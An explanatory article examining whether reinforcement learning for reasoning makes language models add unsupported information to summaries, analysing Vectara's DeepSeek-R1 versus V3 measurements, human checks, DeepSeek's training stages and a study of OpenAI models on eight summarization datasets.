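# Does reinforcement learning for reasoning erode faithfulness to source documents?

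## What faithfulness to a source means and how reasoning training works

People often use large language models to summarize documents or to answer questions from passages that a search system retrieves. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to reason, which means writing a long chain of thought before answering. The usual method rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. It has made models much better at both, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes them add information that is not in the source document.

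A short news item reports that police searching a warehouse near Ashbourne found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house" and arrested a man in his late 40s. When DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, summarized the item, it described a "cannabis grow house", although the item never mentions cannabis. The example comes from *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, a post by Vectara, a company that sells document-search software and ranks models by how often they hallucinate.

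### Supported by the source, or true

An output is faithful when the source supports every claim in it, whether or not those claims are true. An output is factual when its claims are true, whether or not there is a source. The word "cannabis" is an unsupported addition, meaning a claim that the source neither states nor implies. It is a benign addition because it is correct, according to Vectara, and few readers would object to it. Giving the arrested man a wrong name would also be an unsupported addition, but not a benign one. Moving the search to Sunday would contradict the item, which says Saturday.

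A summary can be faithful to its source without being factually correct, and the reverse. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model summaries labelled by human experts, gives the example of a hypothetical passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, while one saying that water is odourless is true but unfaithful. People use "hallucination" for both unfaithful and false statements, so a claim that a model "hallucinates more" means little unless we know which kind the test measured.

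Even the verdict on "cannabis" is debatable. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished between summaries that misrepresent the document's own material and those that add material from outside. They counted nothing that a reader can infer from the document as either kind of error. Someone who takes "grow house" to mean a place for growing cannabis would therefore judge the summary faithful. *FaithBench* labels cases "questionable" when the answer depends on who is judging.

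Maynez and colleagues also reported no consensus on whether adding true information from outside the source is a fault. They accepted it where it made a summary better and kept it factual. The dispute mattered little in practice in 2020, because over 90% of the outside material their annotators found was wrong. But the pretrained models in their study already had the highest share of true additions, and later models were trained on far more text. Both true and false additions are a problem for a lawyer or doctor who needs to know what the document says, because the two look alike until somebody checks.

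Summarization and answering from retrieved passages are grounded tasks, in which the model should use only the supplied text. A closed-book test supplies a question but no document, so it measures parametric knowledge, which is what the model remembers from training. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two such tests, one of which was TriviaQA with its accompanying Wikipedia excerpts removed. A lower score on such a test is evidence about factuality, but it does not show that the model would misreport a document it was given.

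In research on reasoning models, "faithfulness" can also mean that a chain of thought reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, say that many researchers confuse the two meanings. They are independent. A model could summarize an article perfectly after a chain of thought that had no influence on the summary, and a chain of thought could accurately record the decision to write an unsupported word such as "cannabis".

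Results about the second property are mixed. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, conclude from the literature that reasoning models' chains of thought are more faithful than those of other models, though far from perfect. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that alters the reasoning and tests how this affects the answer, found that adding reinforcement learning after imitation training can lower this kind of faithfulness. Neither finding shows whether models add information that isn't in a source. From here on, "faithfulness" means faithfulness to the source, including where researchers check each sentence of a chain of thought against a passage.

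### How the reward reaches the words

Reinforcement learning for chat models used to depend on a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of models, replaced the reward model with a verification function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The function returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* applied the method to mathematics problems with known solutions and to instructions where a program can check whether the model complied.

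DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known use. To train a model called R1-Zero, the company rewarded mathematical answers that matched the known result and code that passed test cases. It gave a second reward, of equal weight, to outputs that put the reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. A reward that depends on the final answer and not on any part of its justification is called an outcome-only reward. During training, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew steadily longer.

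The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced. For each question the current model writes a group of answers (16 for R1-Zero), and the program gives each one a reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

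Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Every token (roughly a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A limit on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes moderate.

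Suppose the model is given the Ashbourne item and asked where the police found the plants. It writes four answers. Two name the warehouse near Ashbourne and get a reward of 1, and two name somewhere else and get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Suppose also that one correct answer only quotes the item, while the other adds that neighbours had complained of a smell for weeks, though the item mentions neither neighbours nor a smell. The second answer still gets an advantage of +1 on every token, including those of the invented complaint.

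*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) explains that all correct answers in a group get the same advantage, which depends only on the proportion of answers that are correct. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is about +1.73. So a correct answer reached by making something up is reinforced more strongly when the other attempts fail.

The reward does not necessarily favour invention. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if invented details are as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the updates for and against them should roughly cancel. Invention can spread only if it is more common in right answers, or if training changes the model's habits in a way that the reward does not correct. Most RLVR also involves no source passage. A model training on competition mathematics sees no articles, so any effect on its summaries has to carry over from a very different task.

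### Three ways to make a reasoning model

Yao and colleagues sort reasoning models by how they were trained. The most common route, which Hu and colleagues call the dominant recipe, is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example chains of thought, followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B were trained this way. A developer can also skip the imitation and use reinforcement learning alone, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The cheapest route is distillation, which is SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model, with no reinforcement learning of the student. DeepSeek's small "R1-Distill" models were distilled, so if they are less faithful than the models they started from, their own reinforcement learning cannot be the cause.

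DeepSeek-R1 is a poor example of pure RLVR. Its developers fine-tuned it on thousands of conversational examples, applied reinforcement learning, ran another round of SFT that included material unrelated to reasoning, and then applied more reinforcement learning. For the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that final stage, they added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored how useful and relevant the final response was to the user. Such a reward could plausibly encourage DeepSeek-R1 to add helpful facts that aren't in the source, and that effect would not come from training on mathematics or code.

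### Why faithfulness might fall, and why it might rise

The simplest argument for erosion is that the reward may not check whether the model read the source correctly. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, point out that a correct answer can rest on a misreading of the passage. An outcome-only reward then reinforces the misreading, which may produce a wrong answer to the next question. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, argue that such a sparse reward also encourages over-confidence. A related worry is that when the source cannot answer a question, the faithful reply is to say so, but a grading program that expects an answer gives that reply no reward. Hu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain.

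Recall from memory could explain how invention leads to success. In *MedAgent-R1*, a study of medical question answering with search, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) argue that a model can reach a correct answer with less effort by guessing from memory and attaching a superficial citation than by working through the evidence. They describe a model that retrieves a guideline and rightly recommends a heart drug, but cites from memory a 38% reduction in events when the trial showed 14%. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding models for correct answers to factual questions improved their recall of facts. Better recall may also make models more likely to add remembered facts to a summary, though the improvement alone doesn't show that it does.

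This seems to be the strongest argument for erosion, but it applies only when the model remembers the answer. A model is unlikely to remember which warehouse the police searched. On a question like that, reading the passage is the only dependable way to earn the reward, so the training should make the model better at reading.

Forgetting is a weaker explanation. Developers teach chat models to follow instructions such as "use only the text below", and later training on mathematics might weaken that habit. *Tulu 3* reports that models which moved further from their starting point under RLVR typically had lower average benchmark scores. Yet its final 8-billion-parameter model improved from 81.1 to 82.4 on a test of instruction following after a run that included instruction tasks. Yao and colleagues compared how much different training methods change a model's parameters and concluded that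 forgetting cannot simply explain hallucination, but they measured closed-book hallucination. Hu and colleagues cite cases closer to the concern about instruction following, in which reasoning models kept thinking after being told to answer directly.

Finally, reasoning training could reduce faithfulness by making models elaborate more, since each added claim is another chance of error. If each claim in a summary had a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a summary with five claims would contain at least one unsupported claim about 10% of the time, and a summary with ten claims about 18% of the time. Vectara hypothesizes that DeepSeek-R1 is "overhelping", adding what seems relevant even when instructed to keep to the text. This argument applies only if the final output becomes fuller. The increase in length that DeepSeek measured in R1-Zero was in the whole response,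 most of which is chain of thought that a summary's reader may never see.

The same chain of thought could also improve faithfulness. A model that writes at length before answering can go back to the text, list its contents and remove any claim the passage doesn't support. R1-Zero learned to verify its work and try other approaches without being shown examples of either. Wang and colleagues describe several tools that detect hallucinations by having a model split a text into claims and reason about each, so models can do this kind of checking. It is less clear whether they do it unprompted. Hu and colleagues cite work in which reflection mostly confirmed the first answer. Learning to check that an equation balances also may not carry over to checking that a source used the word "cannabis".

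### What a comparison can show

There are arguments on both sides, so the question has to be settled by measurement. Researchers have compared models in three ways. The most controlled is to test one model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same documents and the same prompt. Only this comparison can attribute a change in faithfulness to the training. Even then, the trained model usually thinks for longer, so the change could come from the training or from the extra thinking unless the experimenter separates the two effects.

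Comparing sibling models is much easier, because anyone can query two released products. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, were trained from the same base model. But R1 differs from V3 in its extra rounds of SFT and its helpfulness reward as well as its reasoning training, so a gap in faithfulness could come from any of these.

Some models, including Qwen3-32B, can answer with thinking switched on or off. Both modes use the same parameters, so comparing them shows the effect of thinking before answering. The comparison can't show the effect of training, because the training had already changed the parameters that both modes use. Yao and colleagues nevertheless put Qwen3-32B with and without thinking in the same table as the DeepSeek siblings, as evidence about SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

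All these comparisons need a way to measure how well a source supports a text. Evaluators can use a detector, which is a small model trained to score this, or an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to do the same task. With a detector, the evaluator scores each output against its source and picks a cut-off. The hallucination rate is the share of outputs that score below the cut-off. Each of those outputs counts equally, so a summary that wrongly adds the word "cannabis" can raise the rate as much as one that misidentifies the man the police arrested. Vectara, whose detector is called HHEM, calculates the rate only over the articles that a model agreed to summarize.

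## DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 summarizing the same articles

The debate began soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when Vectara had R1 and its sibling model V3 summarize the articles in its hallucination leaderboard. Vectara's detector, HHEM, flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's. Vectara published the figures in *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, and the news site Semafor reported them within weeks. By May, general newspapers were carrying a wider claim. The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, reported that new reasoning systems were producing incorrect information more often. That claim is about factuality, whereas Vectara had measured faithfulness to source articles.

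Besides HHEM, Vectara used LLM judges, following the method of FACTS, Google's test of whether answers stay within a supplied document. FACTS averages the judgments of three general models, and Vectara reported a result for each pair of them. Vectara then ran the same tests on two OpenAI models, the reasoning model o1 and the ordinary chat model GPT-4o.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
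|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Flagged by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| Flagged by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |
| Mean HHEM score | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median HHEM score | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
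| Standard deviation of HHEM scores | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

R1 did worse than V3 on every instrument, and Vectara stressed this agreement. But the gap was more than ten percentage points with HHEM and only a little over one with the judges. The published percentages are consistent with a set of about 1,000 articles, which would mean that HHEM flagged roughly 100 more summaries from R1 than from V3, and the judges flagged 11 to 14 more. Chance could not plausibly explain the HHEM gap. If the two models' errors were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the judges' about one time in ten. The three pairs of judges share members, so their agreement adds little evidence.

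### Equal medians and a fourfold gap

HHEM scores each summary from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). The median score was 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so a typical summary from either model looked well supported, but R1's hallucination rate was nearly four times as high as V3's.

Both facts can be true because the hallucination rate depends only on how many summaries fall below the cut-off. Suppose a model writes 100 summaries that all score about 0.93. If 14 of them drop to 0.2, the median hardly moves, because the middle summary still scores about 0.93, but the hallucination rate goes from 0% to 14%. The mean falls and the standard deviation rises, which is the pattern in R1's scores.

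The average scores cast doubt on Vectara's explanation that R1 writes many more borderline summaries. Suppose that the 85.7% of R1's summaries that HHEM passed had a mean score of 0.92, like V3's. The flagged summaries must then average about 0.22 to give the overall mean of 0.82. Scores split this way would have a standard deviation of about 0.25, close to the 0.23 that Vectara reported. A score of 0.22 is not borderline, so HHEM was probably confident about most of the summaries it flagged, but its confidence doesn't measure how serious the additions were.

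The cut-off itself is uncertain. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Vectara recommends treating scores above 0.5 as consistent with the source. V3's published figures do not fit that value. When scores have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the largest share that can lie 0.42 or more below the mean is

$$\frac{0.06^2}{0.06^2 + 0.42^2} \approx 0.02$$

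At most 2% of V3's summaries could therefore have scored below 0.5, but Vectara reported a rate of 3.9%. Either the company used a cut-off above 0.6 or one of the published figures is wrong. Changing the cut-off would change both models' rates and probably the ratio between them, so "four times as many hallucinations" applies to one cut-off on one detector.

### Three more pairs of siblings

In its follow-up post, Vectara listed HHEM's results for four pairs of related models. The reasoning model had the higher rate every time:

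| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Ordinary model's rate | Reasoning model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | o1 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% | 16.1% |

All four reasoning models had more flagged summaries than their non-reasoning counterparts, but two of the gaps are tiny. In a set of about 1,000 articles, Google's thinking model had about five more and o1 had about nine more, differences that could easily be chance. The two large gaps are for DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, both open-weight models from Chinese companies.

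The LLM judges reversed the order of the OpenAI models, with every pair of judges flagging o1 less often than GPT-4o, by half a percentage point. GPT-4o was also one of the judges, but favouring its own writing would have had the opposite effect, and the reversal also appears when Claude and Gemini judge without it. Half a point is only about five summaries, so it is reasonable to conclude that o1 and GPT-4o were about equally faithful on these articles and that neither HHEM nor the judges could distinguish them.

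That near-equality suggests that reasoning training doesn't always make summaries much less faithful, since o1 was among the strongest reasoning models of its time. In its first post, Vectara similarly thought it too early to say that reasoning models hallucinate more in general, and suggested that DeepSeek could perhaps have avoided the loss with more careful training. Nobody outside OpenAI can check what the company did differently, because it released neither o1's chains of thought nor its training recipe (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*). DeepSeek published its recipe, so R1 is the better case to study.

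### Giving V3 the thoughts of R1

Vectara tried to separate the effect of R1's thinking from the effect of its training. For each article, it inserted R1's chain of thought into V3's prompt and told V3 to use this reasoning to write a concise summary. If the chain of thought caused R1's higher hallucination rate, V3's rate should have risen towards R1's. Instead it was 3.3%, slightly lower than V3's usual 3.9%.

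| | Without R1's thoughts | With R1's thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| V3 writes the summary | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| R1 writes the summary | not tested | 14.3% |

The right-hand column gives the most informative comparison. The article and the chain of thought are the same in both cells, but the rate is 3.3% when V3 writes the summary and 14.3% when R1 does. The main remaining difference is the models' parameters, which differ because of training. The experiment therefore counts against the content of the thoughts as the cause and leaves R1's training as the leading candidate.

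Giving R1's thoughts to V3 does not settle whether thinking causes R1's higher hallucination rate, because Vectara did not also have R1 summarize the articles without thinking. If R1's rate had stayed at about 14%, its training would have changed how it writes summaries whether or not it thinks first. If the rate had fallen to about 4%, the thoughts would be part of the cause, but only in a model trained to act on them. V3 received R1's thoughts as text in a prompt and may have treated them as somebody else's notes, to check against the article. The request for a concise summary could also have lowered V3's rate by leaving less room for additions.

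Vectara also tested V3 with "Let's think step-by-step" added to its prompt. The share of summaries flagged fell from 3.9% to 1.5%, a larger drop than chance would normally produce, so thinking before answering seems to have made V3 more faithful. But V3's prompted reasoning may have little in common with R1's long deliberations, so the result cannot show that thinking helps R1.

The company took the same view in public. In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates alarmingly more than other AI models* (2025), Ofer Mendelevitch, Vectara's head of developer relations, blamed fine-tuning rather than reasoning itself. He said that when you train a model to reason, you have "to make sure you maintain a lot of other capabilities". Under this forgetting explanation, R1 lost a tendency to avoid adding things, which V3 kept. The transplant experiment fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the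 idea that training gave R1 a new tendency to add things.

### What human readers found

To check HHEM's results, Vectara had five annotators read both models' summaries of 50 articles, chosen at random from those for which HHEM had flagged only one of the two summaries. The annotators judged 46 of the 50 R1 summaries and 19 of the 50 V3 summaries unfaithful. They then separated benign additions from the rest.

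| | Unfaithful | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

Almost all of the difference between the models lies in the benign additions. In one of Vectara's examples, the source was the title *Weekly Idol* and a sentence naming the show's two hosts, and R1 added that it was a South Korean television show. In another, the source was a line about the film *Rio*, and R1 added that the film was animated. In a third, the source gave case numbers as of 14 March for an unnamed disease, and R1 wrote "COVID-19". Each source was a fragment that didn't say what its subject was, and R1 filled the gap correctly. A person summarizing such a fragment for a stranger might well do the same.

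Without the benign additions, the count is 13 to 12, so a user who minds only additions that could mislead has no reason, on this evidence, to prefer either model. There is still reason to prefer V3 when a summary must contain only information from the document.

The main limit on the near-tie is how Vectara chose the articles. The annotators read only summaries of articles on which HHEM's verdicts for the two models differed, which were at most 18.2% of the set (the sum of the two hallucination rates). Either model may have made serious errors on the remaining articles that HHEM missed, so the figures of 13 and 12 cannot be turned into rates for the whole set. The figures are also so small that a near-tie could occur even if one model's true number of serious errors were twice the other's.

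The tie is more striking because the selection should have made R1 look worse. HHEM had flagged exactly one summary in each pair, and its verdicts matched the annotators' on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. These figures imply that HHEM flagged between 40 and 46 of R1's summaries and only between 4 and 10 of V3's. Most of V3's summaries were in the sample because they had passed, but the annotators still found 12 V3 summaries with errors that were not benign.

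By the same arithmetic, HHEM had passed between 12 and 15 of V3's 19 unfaithful summaries. Nearly a third of the V3 summaries that passed in this sample were unfaithful. The sample was mostly articles on which HHEM had flagged R1, and such articles may make any model more likely to add things, so the share across all of V3's summaries is probably lower. But if one in twenty of V3's passes were a mistake, its true rate of unfaithful summaries would be roughly double the published 3.9%. Counting every unsupported addition, the gap between the models may be much less than fourfold.

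### How far the annotators agreed with each instrument

Vectara used the same 100 summaries to compare HHEM with LLM judges, which it tested with three prompts. The first was a simple question about whether the summary contained hallucinations. The second was the FACTS prompt, which has the judge think step by step. The third was a version of the FACTS prompt that has the judge go through the summary sentence by sentence. The last two rows below, calculated from the annotators' counts, are the scores a judge would get without reading anything.

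| Method | Agreement on R1's summaries | Agreement on V3's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| LLM judge, simple prompt | 14% | 63% |
| LLM judge, FACTS prompt | 17% | 67% |
| LLM judge, sentence by sentence | 78% | 62% |
| Passing every summary | 8% | 62% |
| Flagging every summary | 92% | 38% |

With the simple prompt, the judge did hardly better than one that passes everything. The FACTS prompt was little better, and Vectara had used the FACTS method to get the low rates of 3% to 4% for R1 in its first post. Those rates are therefore no evidence that R1 was faithful in the strict sense, because the judges were missing most of the additions that people noticed.

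Vectara attributes this low agreement to benign additions, which a general model may accept because they match facts it learned in training. But benign additions cannot explain all of the disagreement. Agreement on 17% of 50 summaries means the judge correctly flagged at most nine of the 46 unfaithful ones. Even if all nine were among the 13 summaries with non-benign errors, the judge missed at least four of those 13.

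Asking the judge to work sentence by sentence raised its agreement on R1's summaries from 17% to 78%. Much of the gap between HHEM and the judges therefore came from how closely the judge was told to check, and a general model can find most of these additions when told to check each sentence. However, agreement on V3's summaries fell from 67% to 62%.

HHEM did best overall, with an average agreement of 79% across the two models. But Vectara had chosen the sample based on HHEM's own results, so most of it consisted of R1 summaries that HHEM had flagged and V3 summaries that it had passed. Flagging every R1 summary and passing every V3 summary, without reading any of them, would have averaged 77%, so the 79% is weak evidence of how good HHEM is.

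Vectara also looked at which words most influenced HHEM's score. In the three examples it published, these words included the unsupported ones, such as "animated". This suggests that HHEM was reacting to the additions themselves, although three examples are only an illustration.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the result. It offers a free version of HHEM and a better one in its paid platform. Its follow-up post presents the agreement figures as a reason to choose HHEM over LLM judges, and ends by inviting readers to sign up for a trial. This interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and Vectara published the judges' lower rates and the annotators' counts, which are the best evidence against a simple reading of its headline. But it is a reason to have the result checked with another organization's tool as well.

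### What separates the training of R1 from that of V3

If R1's training made it add more, reinforcement learning was not necessarily the part responsible, because V3 was also trained with it. Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with GRPO. Some of V3's fine-tuning examples came from an internal model of the R1 series.

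R1's training alternated two rounds of SFT with two of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, most of the conversational examples in the first round of SFT began as R1-Zero outputs, which people and then a language model rewrote to sound more natural. The rewards in the reinforcement learning that followed included one for keeping the chain of thought in one language. The resulting model then wrote solutions to reasoning problems, and about 600,000 of these went into the second round of SFT. Another 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and included some of V3's fine-tuning data.

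Marjanović and colleagues note that the second round of SFT started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not from the model that reinforcement learning had just produced. This discarded the parameter changes from the earlier reinforcement learning, so that training could influence R1 only through the 600,000 solutions that R1 then learned to imitate. Only the last stage of reinforcement learning directly changed the parameters that Vectara tested. R1 gained much of its reasoning ability the way a distilled model does, by learning to imitate a stronger reasoner's text.

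The additions may come from the SFT examples. For tasks unrelated to reasoning, DeepSeek wanted chains of thought that begin by working out who the user is and what the user really needs, including "unstated needs". This is sensible for an open question, but when the task is to summarize two lines about *Weekly Idol*, it could lead a model to conclude that the user would like to know what *Weekly Idol* is. If R1 learned its habit this way, it did so by imitating examples, not through rewards for correct mathematics.

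The helpfulness reward that DeepSeek added near the end of training is another candidate. To train the reward model, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It instructed V3 to write its own answer first, correct inaccurate information in the two answers, and judge how helpful, relevant and concise they were. V3 also had to identify important missing information that "would be beneficial to include". The prompt did not include a check on whether an answer stayed within a supplied text. A judge following it would mark down an answer that added false information but might well prefer one that added true and useful information from outside the text.

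DeepSeek's scores at each stage show that the last round of reinforcement learning had a large effect on style. The score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, where a language model compares answers to users' questions, and from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar test. On AIME, the mathematics competition, it rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. If the additions came from this stage, reinforcement learning would have caused them, but probably through the reward for pleasing users rather than the reward for correct answers.

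The same tables give some support to forgetting as an explanation. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its output, the base model scored 58.6 and R1-Zero scored 46.6, so reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone did weaken this ability. The later stages restored it, and the finished R1 scored 83.3, against 86.1 for V3. A difference of under three points seems too small to explain a fourfold gap in the hallucination rate measured by HHEM, though following a rule about format is a different skill from keeping outside knowledge out of a summary.

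R1 seems to understand documents at least as well as V3. It scored 82.5 to V3's 73.3 on FRAMES, which tests question answering from long documents, and 92.2 to V3's 91.6 on DROP, which asks questions about a passage. Marjanović and colleagues found that when a prompt contradicted what R1 had learned in training, R1 usually mentioned the conflict in its chain of thought and then followed the prompt, which suggests that it does not tend to override its sources. These results fit the human check, in which R1 mostly added true details that the source did not mention. R1 also recalls somewhat more facts than V3 on SimpleQA, a closed-book test, so it may have more of them to add. Tests like FRAMES and DROP would not detect these additions, because they grade only whether the answer is right.

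DeepSeek kept a checkpoint after each of the first three training stages and published each checkpoint's scores on about twenty benchmarks, none of which measures unsupported additions in summaries. Running the same articles through those checkpoints would show whether the additions began when the model was trained to imitate conversational reasoning, when it was rewarded for correct answers, or in the final steps that rewarded helpfulness.

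## OpenAI's reasoning models on eight summarization datasets, and the effect of longer thinking

DeepSeek-R1 added more information that wasn't in the source to its summaries than DeepSeek-V3 did, but Vectara found no clear difference between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested OpenAI's models on a wider range of documents and concluded that the reasoning models are more faithful than a non-reasoning one.

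The study ran GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, with a plain prompt and then with eight strategies meant to make it reason. It also gave the plain prompt to three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, all set to medium effort. The eight datasets covered news articles, groups of related news articles, chat conversations, Reddit posts, how-to guides, scientific papers, chapters of novels, and tables from scientific papers. Each system summarized 100 documents from each dataset. The plain prompt already told the model not to introduce information missing from the text.

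Some strategies give the model extra material, such as key sentences it has extracted or questions it has asked and answered about the document. Others have it plan first, or summarize the document in pieces and merge the results. One has the model revise its own draft repeatedly, and another has it write several drafts, from which a judge picks the best. The "chain-of-thought" strategy is misnamed, because it tells GPT-4.1 to identify the main people, dates and events "internally" and output only the summary. GPT-4.1 has no hidden chain of thought, so it wrote nothing before the summary, and the strategy tests the effect of extra instructions rather than extra thinking.

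### The detectors' scores

Yuan and Zhang measured faithfulness with two detectors, SummaC and AlignScore. Higher scores are better on both, but their scales are not comparable. The table gives averages over the eight datasets, for prompts with no examples and prompts with two example summaries.

| System | SummaC, no examples | AlignScore, no examples | SummaC, two examples | AlignScore, two examples |
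|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 34.13 | 72.18 | 35.27 | 57.58 |
| GPT-4.1, "chain of thought" | 33.01 | 60.89 | 33.01 | 60.89 |
| GPT-4.1, cite sentences | 33.57 | 62.24 | 32.05 | 59.66 |
| GPT-4.1, extract then summarize | 33.83 | 61.72 | 33.11 | 59.51 |
| GPT-4.1, question and answer | 32.11 | 62.06 | 31.95 | 62.67 |
| GPT-4.1, summarize in pieces | 30.68 | 67.25 | 30.37 | 61.95 |
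| GPT-4.1, plan then write | 29.51 | 60.27 | 29.85 | 60.57 |
| GPT-4.1, revise repeatedly | 31.65 | 60.13 | 31.10 | 59.51 |
| GPT-4.1, best of several drafts | 30.96 | 60.03 | 31.44 | 58.22 |
| o1 | 33.71 | 65.70 | 33.44 | 65.35 |
| o3 | 32.83 | 69.63 | 33.27 | 63.42 |
| GPT-5 | 34.50 | 72.86 | 35.92 | 70.04 |

GPT-5 has the highest score in every column. Without examples, every prompted strategy scores below the plain prompt. Yuan and Zhang conclude that a model's internal reasoning helps faithfulness, while prompted reasoning may weaken it. But without examples, GPT-5 leads plain GPT-4.1 by less than one point on each detector, and o1 and o3 score below plain GPT-4.1 on both. With examples, GPT-5 leads by 12.5 points on AlignScore but only 0.65 on SummaC.

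Most of the large differences on AlignScore come from single datasets. Without examples, four of the strategies score below 12 on CNN/DM, the set of single news articles, where plain GPT-4.1 scores 83 and GPT-5 scores 92. SummaC scores for the same summaries do not collapse. Excluding CNN/DM, those four strategies average 67 to 69 on AlignScore, plain GPT-4.1 averages 71 and GPT-5 averages 70. GPT-5's lead disappears, and the apparent harm from the four strategies shrinks to one to three points. With examples, about 60% of GPT-5's lead on AlignScore comes from scientific papers.

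The published tables also seem to contain errors. The "chain-of-thought" scores are identical with and without examples on all eight datasets. With examples, o1's scores on three datasets match the "chain-of-thought" scores to the second decimal. The results without examples also fall into two groups. On chapters of novels, eight systems have AlignScores between 96 and 99, while o1 and three of the strategies score between 67 and 73, a range typical of the results with examples. Those four rows may come from a different run, so o1's score without examples is a poor basis for comparison with GPT-4.1.

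Yuan and Zhang also report a trade-off between faithfulness and similarity to human-written summaries. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. Across the twelve systems, the correlation between BERTScore and AlignScore was −0.685 (p = 0.014). But the three reasoning models have the lowest similarity scores and account for much of this correlation. Among the nine versions of GPT-4.1, the published averages give a correlation of only about −0.3, which could easily be chance. GPT-5's summaries may be less similar to the human-written ones just because they are longer, averaging 36% of the source's length against 29% for plain GPT-4.1.

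### Two human readers and an LLM judge

Two doctoral students rated the faithfulness of summaries from five of the systems on a scale from 1 to 5. These were summaries of the scientific papers, scientific tables and how-to guides. Yuan and Zhang also used G-Eval, an LLM judge, to rate summaries from all eight datasets on the same criteria.

| System | Human readers | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.42 | 4.96 |
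| GPT-4.1, best of several drafts | 4.27 | 4.99 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 4.22 | 4.97 |
| GPT-4.1, summarize in pieces | 4.22 | 4.98 |
| GPT-4.1, extract then summarize | 3.98 | 4.99 |

The readers also rated GPT-5 highest, which is better evidence for its faithfulness than a lead of less than a point on a detector. They rated it only 0.2 points above plain GPT-4.1 overall, and on how-to guides they preferred plain GPT-4.1 (4.60 against 4.45). They did not rate o1 or o3, so their ratings are evidence about GPT-5 and not about reasoning models in general.

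The readers saw no loss of faithfulness when GPT-4.1 summarized in pieces or chose among several drafts, although both methods had received lower AlignScore ratings. Summarizing in pieces can still cause mistakes. One guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks recommends lengths of 2–3 inches for cooking but allows longer sticks for eating raw. When GPT-4.1 summarized the guide in pieces, it dropped this distinction and gave 2–3 inches as the length for every stick.

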